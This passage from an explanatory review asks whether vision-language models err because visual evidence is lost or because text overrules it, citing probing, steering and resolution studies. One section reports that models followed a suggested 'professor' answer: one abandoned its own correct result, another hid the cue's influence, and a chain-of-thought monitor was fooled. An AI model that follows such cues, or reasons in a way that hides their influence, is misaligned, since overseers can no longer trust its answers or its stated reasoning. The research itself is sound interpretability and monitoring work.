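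Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested whether the chain of thought reveals the cue's influence by having another model read it. This monitor was either told about the cue and asked whether it had influenced the answer, or not told and asked whether the answer came from the image. The study scores how well each judgment detects the cue's influence, not how often the chain of thought states it. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length, mentioned the cues more often than the older Qwen2.5-VL, so the informed monitor could detect their influence more easily. The uninformed monitor had more difficulty with Qwen3-VL-Thinking because the model's long, detailed reasoning about the diagram made the answer seem to come from the image.

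In one printed example, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly works out a length of $2\sqrt{3}$ from the diagram and checks it by another method, but then chooses 6 because the professor did. This is the clearest case of overruling in any of these studies, since the model writes out the correct result before rejecting it. The uninformed monitor still judged the answer to be visually grounded, although its instructions exclude answers that abandon the visual observations.

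In the other example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B misidentifies a pair of angles and calculates 55°, which is not among the options. It then gives the suggested answer, 90°, without mentioning the cue. Here the cue supplied an answer after the model's own mistake had left it without a valid option. Both answers follow the cue, but the text overrode a correct reading of the diagram only in the first example.

### Readable but unused

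If a probe can recover the visual evidence when the model answers wrongly, this suggests the evidence was not lost. It is only weak evidence that the model overruled it, because the model may not use what the probe reads. Suppose an image token stores its colour in the third dimension of its state, and a probe learns to read that dimension. Text positions read the image token through value matrices, and if all of these give the third dimension a weight of zero, the colour never reaches the text positions. The probe would identify the colour correctly every time even though the answer never depended on it.

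Late image-token states can stay readable after the model has largely stopped using them, so a probe on those states could succeed even when the model answers wrongly, whatever caused the error.

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore intervenes on the hidden states as well as decoding them. The model receives the same image after each of two prompts, which make different objects the subject of the question. The average difference between an object's states in the two roles gives a steering vector. If adding this vector changes the model's answer, the model uses the information that the probe found.

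A convincing case of overruling would also need evidence that the visual answer was a likely candidate at some point. The FADE experiments described earlier provide a little, since the correct answer was often probable in middle layers before the model answered wrongly. The curves in the blue-banana study average over right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether "blue" ever led in the runs that ended with "yellow".

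### Where the model does lose the evidence

Some visual evidence is lost before it reaches the language model. LLaVA-1.5's encoder works on images of 336 by 336 pixels. Preprocessing shrinks a phone photo 4,032 pixels across by a factor of 12, so letters 24 pixels tall on a label become 2 pixels tall. No probe or steering vector can recover that text. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that higher resolution would only reinforce their conclusion, which may be true for a banana that fills the frame but not for the sticker on it.

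Li and colleagues accept that fine detail is lost. They cite earlier work showing that vision encoders discard small objects and precise textures, and they chose coarse attributes to avoid the problem. Their redrawn pictures also kept the layout but lost much of the texture, though the network that drew them may have caused some of that loss.

Most of the evidence for overruling comes from images designed so that the model is unlikely to lose the visual evidence. In WhatIfVis, human annotators had to agree that the image answered the question, and the misleading cues were tested only on problems the model could usually solve. Such studies can show that overruling happens, but not what share of ordinary errors it causes.

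Misreading a diagram is a different failure from missing small print. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues describe a problem that shows two crossing lines and asks for the angle opposite a 50° angle. Two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models treated the angles as adjacent and calculated 130°. The lines and labels were large enough to see, so the models may have encoded them but got their relationship wrong. One of the two had favoured the correct option before it began reasoning, but that could easily be luck. On image-only problems, the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model initially chose the correct option in 108 of 436 cases, about what guessing among four options would give.

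If a probe failed to find a detail in the hidden states, that would be evidence that the model had lost it, but not proof. A stricter test would use two pictures that differ only in that detail, such as whether a small label shows a 5 or a 6. If the image-token states are identical in both runs apart from numerical noise, the model has lost the distinction. If they differ, the evidence may still be too faint for the later layers to use. A probe trained on many such pairs could show how reliably the detail can be recovered.

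### Different questions, different failures

WhatIfVis shows how much the balance depends on the question. The table gives the original models' average pair accuracy in per cent, with the unusual fact presented either as a picture or as a sentence:

| Subject of the question | Picture | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 32.8 | 49.1 |
| Surroundings and other typical features | 20.8 | 50.0 |
| Number | 2.8 | 60.4 |
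| Weight | 0.5 | 29.2 |

The evidence for overruling is strongest for the colour of a large, clearly visible object. The unusual colour is still present in the redrawn pictures, and a vector that contains no particular colour can correct some wrong answers. Even for these objects, the colour in the picture usually outweighs the prior. In eight of the ten models in the blue-banana study, the visual colour led at the final layer for at least 82% of the pictures. In WhatIfVis, models tended to follow the picture too much on colour.

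Misleading text can also overrule evidence that a model has already read correctly, as the professor example shows. Those experiments didn't examine hidden states, so they can't show how often the model reads the diagram and rejects the result, or how often it follows the cue without working out an answer.

For number and weight, the model has more likely failed to extract the answer than lost the visual evidence or overruled it. The legs are still there in the redrawn pictures, and models handle an unusual number far better when a sentence states it. Li and colleagues also suggest that these tasks differ in access to the visual evidence, not in the later decision. If so, weakening the prior won't help much, because the model has no count to put in its place. Writing out the count step by step might help more, as it did with the partly hidden circles in the Composite task.

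Lost visual evidence better explains errors on small print, tiny objects and fine textures, especially in models that shrink every image to a fixed size. For questions about documents, the evidence is mixed. Highlighting the right region corrects some answers without adding any detail, so the encoder could have passed on the details needed for those answers, but most errors remain. A probe for the exact word or digit, trained on other documents and tested only on questions the model got wrong, would show how often the model's hidden states contained the correct text.
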